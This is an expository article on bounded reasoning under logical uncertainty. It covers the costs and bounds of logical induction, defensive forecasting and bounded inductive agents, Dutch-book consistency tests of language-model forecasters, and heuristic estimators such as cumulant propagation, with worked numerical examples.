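Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, used a similar construction to predict sequences of random observations. An *incomplete model* describes some features of a sequence and leaves others open. For example, one might specify that every second bit copies the bit before it, without describing the other bits. Kosoy proved that for any list of such models, some forecasting method eventually agrees with every true model on the list, even if the rest of the sequence can't be predicted. Her proof gives each model its own "gamblers", which profit whenever the forecasts disagree with that model, and assigns them budgets and weights, as LIA does.

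The paper proves only that a gambler with limited losses can't win an unlimited amount, but Kosoy gave an explicit limit in the forum thread. Let ξ(k) be the weight of gambler k and ζ(c) the weight of a budget of c dollars. If gambler k's possible losses have stayed below b dollars, then its possible winnings so far are at most

[sum over all j and c of ξ(j) × ζ(c) × c] / [ξ(k) × (sum of ζ(c) over all c > b)].

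The numerator is the most that all the gamblers can lose together, and the denominator is the total weight of gambler k's copies with budgets above b. With LIA's weights, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2^−(k+b), so the limit is 2 × 2^(k+b). LIA's own limit is 3 × 2^(k+b) because MarketMaker's approximate prices can lose another dollar. Kosoy's forecasts are exact fixed points, but her proof doesn't cover how long they would take to compute.

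Her formula shows that the enormous figure for trader 100 comes mainly from LIA's choice of weights. The weights of an infinite list must have a finite sum, so they can't all be equal, but they don't have to halve from each item to the next. Kosoy's proof uses weights of 1/(k + 1)² for gambler k and 1/c³ for a budget of c dollars. The table compares the resulting limits for b = 1 and gives the number of answers after which equal weights must fall behind in the Benford example.

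| Trader | Limit with LIA's weights | Answers needed | Limit with Kosoy's weights | Answers needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 48 dollars | 30 | 214 dollars | 41 |
| 10 | 6,144 dollars | 66 | 1,620 dollars | 56 |
| 20 | 6.3 million dollars | 119 | 5,906 dollars | 66 |
| 100 | 7.6 × 10^30 dollars | 539 | 136,605 dollars | 90 |

Kosoy's weights are slightly worse for the first few traders and far better for most of the others. But no choice of weights can favor every trader, so someone still has to decide which traders matter most.

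Kosoy suggested favoring traders with short programs by giving a trader a weight of 2^−L if its program is L bits long. This differs from sorting LIA's list by length. There are about 3 × 10^60 programs of up to 200 bits, so a useful 200-bit trader could be roughly that far down a sorted list. It would then start around day 3 × 10^60, with a weight of about 2^−(3 × 10^60).

With a weight of 2^−200, the same trader would need only about 1,060 answers to show that equal weights are worse in the Benford example. (For the weights to have a finite sum, no program on the list can be the beginning of another.) Each extra bit of program length adds about five answers to the number needed, much as a Bayesian learner needs more observations when a hypothesis starts with a lower probability. So the reasoner could give some weight to an enormous number of traders and still learn from a reasonable number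 of answers, if it had enough computing power to simulate them all.

A program's length also depends on the programming language. In Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weights programs by length, the choice of language makes only a limited difference, because a program in one language can include a translator for another. Kosoy didn't know whether two languages would give similar logical inductors, and thought the time limits on traders would complicate the question. The mistake bounds are easier to compare, although comparing them doesn't show how similar the prices would be. If the translator takes 100 bits and the translated trader still runs within its time limit, the bound in the Benford example increases by at most 100 × ln(2), or about 69 nats. Equal weights lose that much in about 525 answers.

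Kosoy also mentioned choosing the traders and their order to suit a particular subject. Someone who wants to predict the first digits of large numbers could start the list with traders that bet on digit frequencies. The guarantees for those traders would then be strong from the first few days. But the user would have to know roughly what kinds of patterns to expect, and the reasoner would be slow to find other kinds.

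### The cost of one day

LIA is impractical mostly because of the work it has to do each day. Suppose the firm trades ten sentences and MarketMaker tries every price in whole cents. Each sentence has 101 possible prices, so there are 101^10, or about 1.1 × 10^20, lists of prices. For each list, MarketMaker has to calculate the firm's gain under all 2^10 = 1,024 assignments of true and false to the ten sentences. The roughly 10^23 checks would take 3.6 million years at a billion checks per second. MarketMaker can stop early if it finds suitable prices, but each additional sentence makes the full search 202 times longer.

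Whole cents also aren't accurate enough for long. On day 20, the firm may gain at most 2^−20 dollars, or about a ten-thousandth of a cent. Unless suitable prices happen to be simple fractions, MarketMaker has to use a finer and finer grid. If the spacing halves every day, the number of price lists for ten sentences grows about a thousandfold per day.

Budgeter's work grows too, because it has to check a trader's losses on everything the trader has bought or sold so far. A trader that bets on ten new sentences a day has traded 300 sentences after 30 days. In the proof that LIA is computable, Budgeter goes through every assignment of true and false to all 300 sentences and keeps those consistent with the theorems, so it has the same counting problem as a reasoner that uses equal weights.

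A programmer has published a Python implementation of LIA that is complete except for the list of all efficient traders, which would have made even simple tests impractical. Instead, the user supplies a trader with each update, starting with the most interesting ones. In one demonstration, a single trader buys the sentence "Socrates is a man" below 80 cents and sells it above that price. The program searches for a price at which the trader gains at most a cent, and finds exactly 80 cents. This shows that the algorithm works as described on a tiny example, but not that it finds useful patterns by itself, since the 80 cents came from the trader.

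The guide estimates that LIA's running time is at least triply exponential in the number of sentences, because there are exponentially many price lists, exponentially many worlds for each list, and an exponential increase in the size of each trader's formula when Budgeter modifies it. But these three factors multiply, so they don't support a triple exponential in the usual sense. With three sentences, 2³ × 2³ × 2³ is 512, whereas 2^(2^(2³)) is about 10^77. For a fixed level of accuracy, the factors suggest a single exponential with a large base, which is already far too slow for a few dozen sentences.

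Garrabrant and colleagues write that they chose their definitions to make the theory clear, not to make the algorithm fast. A cleverer search could certainly save time, although finding fixed points is hard in general. They expect a tradeoff between daily computation and speed of convergence, and the list of traders shows how it could arise. The rule that one trader starts each day is arbitrary. If a thousand started each day, trader 100,000 would start on day 100 instead of day 100,000, and with Kosoy's weights it would need only about 194 answers in the Benford example. But if each new trader also brought one new sentence, each extra trader would make that day's search 202 times longer. The 999 extra traders on a single day would multiply the length of the search by a number with more than 2,300 digits.

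## Do cheaper versions keep a guarantee that holds in finite time?

LIA takes a lot of computation because its list of traders eventually includes every efficient one, it sets prices for all their sentences at once, and it searches for prices at which their combined trades earn almost nothing. A method that needs less computation could use a few traders chosen in advance, take questions one at a time, and accept a rougher approximation.

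*Defensive forecasting* saves computation in all of these ways, and it predates logical induction by eleven years. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer named it in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), although *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the basic idea to the computer scientist Leonid Levin.

### One question at a time

In each round, a forecaster faces a yes-or-no question. A trader announces how many shares it would buy at every possible price p, and this number, S(p), has to vary continuously with p. The forecaster then sets the price, and the answer arrives. If y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the trader gains S(p) × (y − p). Vovk and colleagues give the forecaster this rule:

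- If the trader would buy nothing at some price, choose that price.
- If the trader would buy at every price, choose 1.
- If the trader would sell at every price, choose 0.

The trader never gains anything, whatever the answers are. LIA's MarketMaker uses the same idea, but with only one price to set, we don't need Brouwer's theorem or a search through lists of prices. If the trader buys at a price of 0 and sells at a price of 1, its demand must cross zero at some price in between, and binary search will find that price.

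The rule is only useful if the trader would profit from bad forecasts. Suppose the trader adds up all the past differences between answers and forecasts, and buys that many shares whatever the price. The forecaster then always forecasts 0 or 1. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, point out that it repeats the previous answer if it starts with 0 and breaks ties in favor of 0. The sum of its forecasts never differs from the number of yes answers by more than 1, but if 30.1% of the answers are yes, in no predictable order, its forecasts are completely wrong about 42% of the time. Its average Brier penalty is 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%.

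Perdomo and Recht get better forecasts by giving the trader a demand that depends on the price. For the Brier score, their method needs two running totals over the questions answered so far:

- A is the sum of (y − p).
- B is the sum of (1 − 2p) × (y − p).

The trader's demand at price p is A + (1 − 2p) × B. If A − B is at least 0, the forecast is 1. Otherwise, if A + B is at most 0, the forecast is 0. In all other cases, it is (1 + A/B)/2, the price where demand is zero. The first forecast can be anything, and the example below starts with 50%.

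| Question | A | B | Forecast | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | No |
| 2 | −0.50 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 75% | No |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1.38 | 41% | No |
| 5 | −0.66 | 1.30 | 25% | No |
| 6 | −0.91 | 1.18 | 11% | |

The early forecasts are poor, and the second gives 0% to a true statement, which would incur an infinite penalty under the log score. But the total Brier penalty is bounded from the first question on.

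### The bound for 10,000 questions

Each new answer changes A² + B² by

2 × (y − p) × S(p) + (y − p)² × (1 + (1 − 2p)²).

The first part is twice the trader's gain, so it is never positive. The second part is at most 2. After T answers, A² + B² is therefore at most 2T, so |A| + |B| is at most 2√T.

Now compare the forecaster with someone who gives the same probability a every time. On a single question, the difference between their Brier penalties is

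(y − p)² − (y − a)² = (1 − 2p)(y − p) − (1 − 2a)(y − p) − (p − a)².

If we add this up over all the questions and drop the last term, which only helps the forecaster, the total difference is at most B − (1 − 2a) × A. This can't be more than |A| + |B|, so

forecaster's total penalty ≤ best constant's total penalty + 2√T.

Perdomo and Recht limit A and B separately, which gives a slightly weaker bound of 2√(2T). For 10,000 questions, the extra penalty is at most 283 by their formula and 200 by the formula above.

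Suppose the questions ask whether various powers of 3 begin with a 1, and the answer is yes for 30.1% of them.

| Forecaster | Total Brier penalty on 10,000 questions |
| --- | --- |
| Always 30.1% | 2,104 |
| Defensive forecasting, at worst | 2,304 |
| Equal weights (11.1%) | 2,465 |
| Flat default (50%) | 2,500 |
| Repeating the previous answer | about 4,200 |

So the bound guarantees that defensive forecasting beats equal weights on these questions after about 3,100 answers, even though the method isn't given Benford's law. The guarantee is uniform because the same bound applies to every constant, every order of the questions and every stopping point.

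Each question takes a few arithmetic operations. By contrast, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that the theory of logical inductors gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks.

Other versions of the method may have no formula for the price where demand is zero, but an approximate price is good enough. If demand at the approximate price is always within 0.001 of zero, the bound for 10,000 questions rises only from 200 to 200.1. In the example above, binary search would find such a price in about 20 steps.

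However, the guarantee compares the forecaster only with constant forecasts. If the questions fall into ten classes with different frequencies, we can run a separate copy for each class. With 1,000 questions per class, each copy's loss can exceed that of the best constant for its class by up to 63, or 632 in all. With a hundred classes of 100 questions, the total rises to 2,000, or 0.2 per question, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

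A different choice of trader does much better against a fixed list of competitors. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, proved that defensive forecasting can match the best of K "experts" up to a constant that doesn't grow with the number of questions. For the Brier score, the constant is ln(K)/2. If the experts are the 101 forecasters who always say 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, the constant is about 2.3, and the method is guaranteed to overtake equal weights after about 64 answers instead of 3,100. With a million experts, the constant is only 6.9, but the forecaster must track a million records. The experts may adjust their advice to the forecast itself, as LIA's traders do, provided the advice varies continuously with the forecast.

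### When the questions are mathematical

These bounds assume that each answer arrives before the next forecast. If someone asks all 10,000 questions before any answer is known, A and B stay at zero. A defensive forecaster that keeps its starting value until it gets an answer then forecasts 50% every time, just as the default rule does.

A short, fixed delay weakens the guarantee less. If each answer arrives after nine more forecasts, ten copies of the forecaster can take turns, so that each copy gets the answer to its last question before its next one. The bound for 10,000 questions rises from 200 to 632, and guaranteeing a win over equal weights takes about 31,000 answers. If each answer arrives after 99 more forecasts, the bound rises to 2,000.

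In mathematics, there is no limit on how long an answer can take to arrive, and the answers that arrive quickly are mostly to easy questions. A forecaster could learn from powers of 3 that a computer can multiply out, and then give about 30% for 3 ↑↑↑ 3. This forecast may well be sensible, but the bound applies only to questions with known answers. Perdomo and Recht state explicitly that the bound describes the forecaster's record, and that the belief that the next question will resemble earlier ones is a separate assumption, which no amount of past data can establish.

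Some other assumptions also change:

- Every question has to get an answer. A sentence that the axioms never decide doesn't get one, so it never enters the totals.
- The bound holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and then picks the answer. Except for self-referential sentences, mathematical facts don't react to forecasts, so much of this protection is unnecessary.
- Someone has to choose the experts or classes. No trader starts later in the list and finds a pattern that the user missed.

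A forecaster that takes one question at a time can also give incoherent probabilities to related open questions. For the same distant digit of π, it might assign 20% to "even" and 30% to "odd", and nothing would correct this because it forecasts each separately. To avoid such errors, it would have to forecast the joint outcome of several sentences, which makes the computation difficult again.

### The cost of calibration

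A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Calibration is a weak requirement on its own because, as Vovk and colleagues note, a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information about the individual questions.

Even so, no deterministic method can be exactly calibrated against every sequence. The statistician Philip Dawid gave a sequence in which the answer is yes whenever the forecast is below 50% and no otherwise, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The sentence that is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents uses the same trick. Continuity again helps, because defensive forecasts move toward 50%, and nobody who measures them with limited precision can tell which side of 50% they are on.

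*Smooth calibration* builds this limited precision into the definition. Instead of selecting forecasts of exactly 30%, it weights each forecast by a function f that changes gradually. If f takes values between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1, a version of defensive forecasting guarantees that

|sum of f(p) × (y − p)| ≤ √(8T/3).

Perdomo and Recht give the limit as √(2T), but their general theorem requires an extra factor of 4/3 under the root. For 10,000 questions, the correct limit is 163 instead of 141.

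The guarantee is much weaker for a narrow range of forecasts, because f then has to be steep. For example, if f is 1 at 30% and falls to 0 at 20% and 40%, the limit on the total error is 517. If the forecaster said exactly 30% on 5,000 questions and never came within 10 points of that on the others, the true frequency among those 5,000 could still be as low as about 20% or as high as about 40%.

Vovk and colleagues found that a similar method behaved more sensibly in practice. On 1,000 random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from the fraction of ones so far. When they gave it 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones, the forecasts moved fairly quickly toward 0, and then back up toward 1, with a pause around 50%.

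For yes-or-no questions, all of this takes little computation. For questions with many possible outcomes, *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a lemma by Akimichi Takemura showing that there are still forecasts that never let the trader gain. But finding good forecasts may take too long.

In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, Hazan and Kakade (2012) studied a form of smooth calibration they call weak calibration, for questions with d possible outcomes. They proved that any method that could bring the calibration error down to a small power of the precision ε, in a total running time polynomial in d and 1/ε, would also give a fast way to find approximate *Nash equilibria*. In a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

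The proof makes a forecaster predict what two players will do:

1. The forecaster gives probabilities for every pair of moves.
2. Each player responds with a nearly best move against the forecast of the other player's moves.
3. The forecaster sees the moves and makes its next forecast.

If the forecaster is calibrated, the players' moves match the forecasts on average. The moves are also the players' best responses to those forecasts. So a typical forecast describes strategies that are nearly best responses to each other, which is an approximate equilibrium.

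Problems that reduce to finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game form a class called *PPAD*. A fast calibration method would put all of PPAD in *RP*, the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Most researchers in the field believe this is impossible. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows, under a different assumption, that even checking a forecaster for one kind of miscalibration is hard when there are many outcomes.

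Hazan and Kakade's result applies to anyone who wants calibrated forecasts for linked sentences, but not to the forecaster with two running totals, which answers yes-or-no questions separately. Thirty linked sentences can have over a billion joint outcomes, so even a running time polynomial in the number of outcomes would be too long. The result suggests that no algorithm can achieve even that running time in the worst case if the forecasts must also be very precise. It doesn't rule out weaker goals, such as matching a fixed list of experts.

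### Learning from decisions

Another way to save computation is to estimate only what a decision requires. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent that repeatedly chooses from a finite set of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the reward for the option it chose. The theory draws directly on logical induction, including its focus on strategies that a program can compute efficiently.

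This agent has *hypotheses* in place of LIA's traders. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for it. The agent also estimates the reward it will get. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate, the agent has rejected it for that round. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking its recommended option, and the hypothesis's record is the total reward from its tests minus the total it promised in them.

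Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit. And if it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, that hypothesis's record at those times must go to minus infinity. So the agent may ignore hypotheses that promise very high rewards, but only after testing them and finding that the rewards fall short.

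One of their examples uses the binary digits of π. In round t, the agent can take a known amount x_t or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly x_t. Another always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, both hypotheses' promises hold, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least about 1/2 and at least x_t. To earn that much on average, the agent must take the bet when x_t is below 1/2 and the known amount when it is above.

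Both conditions concern the limit, and so do the results that Oesterheld and colleagues derive from them. If some option always guarantees a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much. If an option pays off randomly, or in a way that can't be distinguished from random using the hypotheses, the agent learns to earn at least that option's average reward. Neither the conditions nor the results restrict the first million bets on π. Oesterheld and colleagues say that the agent need not bet 50-50 "out-of-the-box". They also say that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to offer on an open conjecture.

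An auction gives a finite guarantee for a short list of hypotheses. Give each one some money and let it bid the reward it promises, as long as it can afford to. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate. The hypotheses can't lose more than the money they started with, so at every point,

agent's total reward ≥ sum of the winning bids − total starting money.

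A hypothesis with at least a dollar left can always afford its bid, so the winning bid is at least as high as that hypothesis's promise. Suppose 100 hypotheses start with 2 dollars each. If one of them never falls more than a dollar behind its promises in the rounds it controls, the agent's total reward over 10,000 rounds is at most 200 dollars below the sum of that hypothesis's promises, or 2 cents per round.

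In each round, the agent runs 100 short programs and compares their bids, without searching for a fixed point. To cover an infinite list, it can add hypotheses as slowly as it likes. If it considers q(t) hypotheses in round t and each takes up to g(t) steps, the round takes about q(t) × g(t) steps. But a hypothesis can't help before the agent adds it, and each addition brings in more money that the agent might lose.

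The auction needs prompt rewards, as defensive forecasting needs prompt answers. In the example with π, the longest calculation so far settles only about the first 49 rounds.

### Testing language models for arbitrage

Researchers can check a forecaster for Dutch books on a small set of linked questions without waiting for the answers. They have done this with language models, which now forecast elections, markets and other events.

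Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built sets of related questions from prediction markets and news articles. They asked a model each question separately and applied ten checks to its answers. One check requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to add up to 1. Another, COND, requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both P and Q. They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker using the model's probabilities. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing a check.

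OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were excellent on two simpler measures of consistency, so measured consistency depends a lot on the test.

Inconsistency did predict inaccuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared different forecasters, but not equally well for every check.

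| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, market questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on a college-level knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row suggests that much of the correlation could come from better models being better at everything. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested only a limited selection of forecasters.

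They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by removing its inconsistencies. Their program asks GPT-4o mini a question and its negation, then replaces the answers with the consistent probabilities that a trader would choose. It then corrects the new forecasts in the same way. After four levels of correction, the average violation of the negation check fell from 0.036 to 0.004, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Correcting for paraphrases instead improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175. They conclude that these corrections don't reliably improve accuracy. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question for one level of correction, and 49⁴, or nearly 6 million, for four.

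In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) replaced the separate checks with a single test that finds any Dutch book among a fixed set of events. They gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events about the next day, such as the return falling within a certain range. One model gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges and 81.67% to the two combined. A trader who buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under constraints, finds the largest such profit.

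The average guaranteed profit per dollar of stakes ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could affect their Brier scores. Profits were larger when the questions linked two stocks or several days. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared.

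Neither paper cites any work on logical induction. Both start from de Finetti's Dutch book argument, and they test only for bets that guarantee a profit on a fixed set of questions. Equal weights would pass these tests, even though they are far off on the first digits of powers of 3. A forecaster that assigns 50% to every question passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, including the one for negation, and fails COND and two others.

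Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting forecasts to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that puts 40% on a candidate winning by at least 1 point and 50% on the same candidate winning by at least 5 points. At least one of these must be wrong, but the right correction depends on the evidence behind each number. This may be why correcting the numbers alone improved accuracy so little.

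*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using Dutch books as a training objective, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest something similar. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass such tests without forecasting any better. Training on accuracy may also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, and its arbitrage violations fell even though they hadn't trained it to be consistent. But training on accuracy requires questions whose answers are known.

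## Can a theory of bounded belief start from a finite set of arguments?

LIA and defensive forecasting both improve by comparing their estimates with answers, but in mathematics the answers may never arrive. Mathematicians often make good estimates without them by reasoning about the question's structure. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) of the Alignment Research Center asked whether a program could do the same.

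A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity X and a finite list of arguments, and outputs a best guess at X. For a sentence, X is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so the best guess is a probability. A proof checker can confirm a statement only when given a valid proof, but an estimator has to output a number for every finite list of arguments, including the empty list. It also has to run quickly. The estimator doesn't search for arguments, so a reasoner that stops on day n would give it whatever arguments the reasoner had found by then.

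The estimates start from the *presumption of independence*. If we know the probabilities of A and B but not how A and B are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the probability that both are true. If a later argument shows that A and B are related, we revise the estimate. The mathematician Terence Tao described the same rule in 2012, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to turn it into an algorithm.

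### Counting twin primes

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The example uses a formula for large numbers, but the same reasoning works below a million, where we can check the answer.

There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in this range has a 7.85% chance of being prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for 0.62% of numbers, or about 6,162 pairs.

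But every prime x after 2 is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime x larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then 3 divides x + 2. So x + 2 is indivisible by 3 only half the time, compared with two-thirds of the time for a random number, and we multiply the estimate by 3/4. The same reasoning gives a factor of p(p − 2)/(p − 1)² for every prime p after 2.

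| Latest argument | Estimated number of pairs |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6,162 |
| x + 2 is odd | 12,324 |
| Division by 3 | 9,243 |
| Division by 5 | 8,665 |
| Division by 7 | 8,425 |
| Division by all larger primes | 8,136 |

The true number is 8,169, so the last estimate, made without counting any twin primes, is off by only 0.4%. However, the first argument made the estimate worse, moving it from about 2,000 too low to about 4,200 too high.

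For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the starting estimate is also 6,162. But one number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The estimate is thousands of times too high until someone points this out. Before that correction, the same method gives a probability of 1 to the claim that there are infinitely many such pairs. Christiano and colleagues explain that these probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked a relationship. So an estimator can give a sentence a probability of 1 and still have to revise that probability later.

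Fermat's last theorem shows that this can work well but can also fail badly. The question is whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. For n = 4, the first estimate of the chance that a solution exists is 2.8%. Checking a = 6 lowers it to 2.3%, and noticing that any solution can be scaled up to give larger ones lowers it to 1.4%. Two arguments about how fourth powers are distributed then raise it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of small cases lowers it to about 0.01%.

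For n = 3, the method gives a probability of nearly 1 that a solution exists, and an expected number of about three with a and b up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that produces every large solution from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. The identity changes the probability from nearly 1 to 0. Mathematicians found it centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, but it is far from obvious, and a reasoner that stopped before finding it would wrongly remain almost certain that a solution exists.

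### Reasoning without a track record

A default probability also starts from an assumption, but it changes only when someone proves or refutes the sentence, while an estimate can change after each argument, long before then. One of the estimators that Christiano and colleagues give as a bad example is very close to the default rule. It outputs the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that X could have, given the proofs so far. Like the default rule, it gives 1/2 to each of two unrelated sentences and also to the claim that both are true, whereas the presumption of independence would give that claim 1/4.

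The difference can be enormous, as with SHA-256, a widely used function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. If we treat the steps of the calculation as independent, the probability that a particular input produces 256 zeros is 2^−256. There are 2^256 inputs of 256 bits, so the probability that at least one of them produces 256 zeros is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Nobody will ever check them all, so the default rule would stay at 50% on whether such an input exists. It would also give 50% to a typical input that nobody had tried, which is too high by a factor of about 10^77.

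Christiano and colleagues also compare their approach with logical induction. They say that a logical inductor wouldn't automatically change its probability for the twin prime conjecture (that there are infinitely many twin primes) when it encountered the argument above. It would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had led to good predictions. Christiano and colleagues think that mathematicians also trust these arguments because they often work. In their view, theories of learning from experience might help people judge an estimator, but they aren't estimators themselves.

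On the Benford test, LIA may need hundreds of answers before it is guaranteed to beat equal weights, but an estimator wouldn't need any. It could take the argument for why powers of 3 follow Benford's law, presume that nothing special about the exponent affects the first digit, and output a 30.1% probability that the first digit is 1, even for 3 ↑↑↑ 3.

The conditions on an estimator also apply after every finite list of arguments. Unlike the logical induction criterion, they don't allow the estimates to be bad at first. For example, an estimator that gave 1/2 to everything for its first million arguments would violate them immediately. However, the conditions only restrict how the estimates fit together, whereas LIA's bound on each trader's winnings limits the total error.

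Christiano and colleagues mostly want *deductive* estimators, which don't learn from examples. Suppose a function has 2^256 possible inputs, and we expect its values to add up to about 0. We try 1,000 random inputs and get 7 every time. Most people would now expect a total of about 7 × 2^256. A deductive estimator would raise its estimate by only 7,000, the sum of those 1,000 values. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that random samples are more convincing here than a heuristic argument, and that realistic reasoning needs both. They leave samples out because samples don't show why the function behaves as it does. But someone who has to stop and wants the best available number would also want to use the samples.

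Another difference concerns sentences with very low probability. The paper calls an estimator *sound* if no set of arguments can permanently push a true sentence's probability to 0. Non-dogmatism gives logical inductors a version of soundness, because they keep some probability on any sentence the axioms don't refute. Christiano and colleagues consider that a trivial way to be sound. They conjecture that every true sentence has an actual argument that makes it plausible, but doubt that anyone could prove this for an interesting estimator.

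### What an estimator should satisfy

The 2022 paper lists six properties, two of which it states only informally.

| Property | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are on the list |
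| Irrelevant arguments (informal) | An argument with no bearing on X doesn't change the estimate |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change the estimate |
| Presumption of independence (informal) | If no argument relates X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six. They did not require every argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even valid arguments can fail to do this, as the first correction for twin primes did.

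Someone can therefore mislead an estimator by choosing arguments selectively. Suppose X is the sum of 10,000 terms, each of which is 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. The default estimate is 0, which will typically be off by about 100. Each argument is a calculation of one term. Someone who wants a high estimate can present only the calculations of the roughly 5,000 positive terms, which raises the estimate to about 5,000.

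Letting an opponent respond doesn't always fix this. Suppose 3,000 terms are 2 and 6,000 terms are −1, so the true sum is 0. If each side can calculate only 3,000 terms, one side calculates all the 2s and adds 6,000, while the other calculates half the −1s and subtracts 3,000, so the estimate is 3,000. The paper shows that, in a version with infinitely many terms, the estimate can grow forever even though the true sum is finite. An estimator's output is therefore a reasonable guess only if nobody chose the arguments to push it in one direction.

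The most developed estimator in the paper is *cumulant propagation*. It takes a formula made of additions and multiplications and estimates its average value when the inputs are independent, normally distributed random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest version treats all intermediate results as independent, so it estimates the average of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true average is 1. A better version also tracks *covariances*, which measure how two quantities vary together, and correctly gives 1. *Cumulants* extend the idea to three or more quantities. An argument is a list of the groups of quantities whose cumulants the program should track, and the program treats all other cumulants as zero.

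Christiano and colleagues say that this method has every property on the list except respect for proofs. For example, let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the covariance of X and Y is 0.9, the covariance of Y and Z is also 0.9, and nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. The program sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2.

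A square can't be negative, so the program could replace negative estimates with 0, but this would throw away what it had calculated and break linearity. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42. For covariances, the program can always find a guess like this in a reasonable time. For relationships among more quantities, the authors knew of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

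In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) studied the simpler problem of estimating how often a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on random inputs. He found an efficient algorithm that has both linearity and respect for proofs. It lists the constraints that these properties put on the estimates and satisfies them using linear programming. However, uninformative arguments can change its estimates, and it can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Neyman proved that, unless P = PP, no efficient algorithm with these two properties can always keep its estimates between 0 and 1. If P = PP, a fast program could always tell whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, which complexity theorists generally believe is impossible.

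So these three properties conflict if the estimator has to be fast. An estimator with unlimited time could calculate the true frequency and satisfy all of them.

### Errors that the estimator can't predict

Linearity and respect for proofs still allow some very unnatural estimators. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) looks for another condition to rule these out, starting from the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors.

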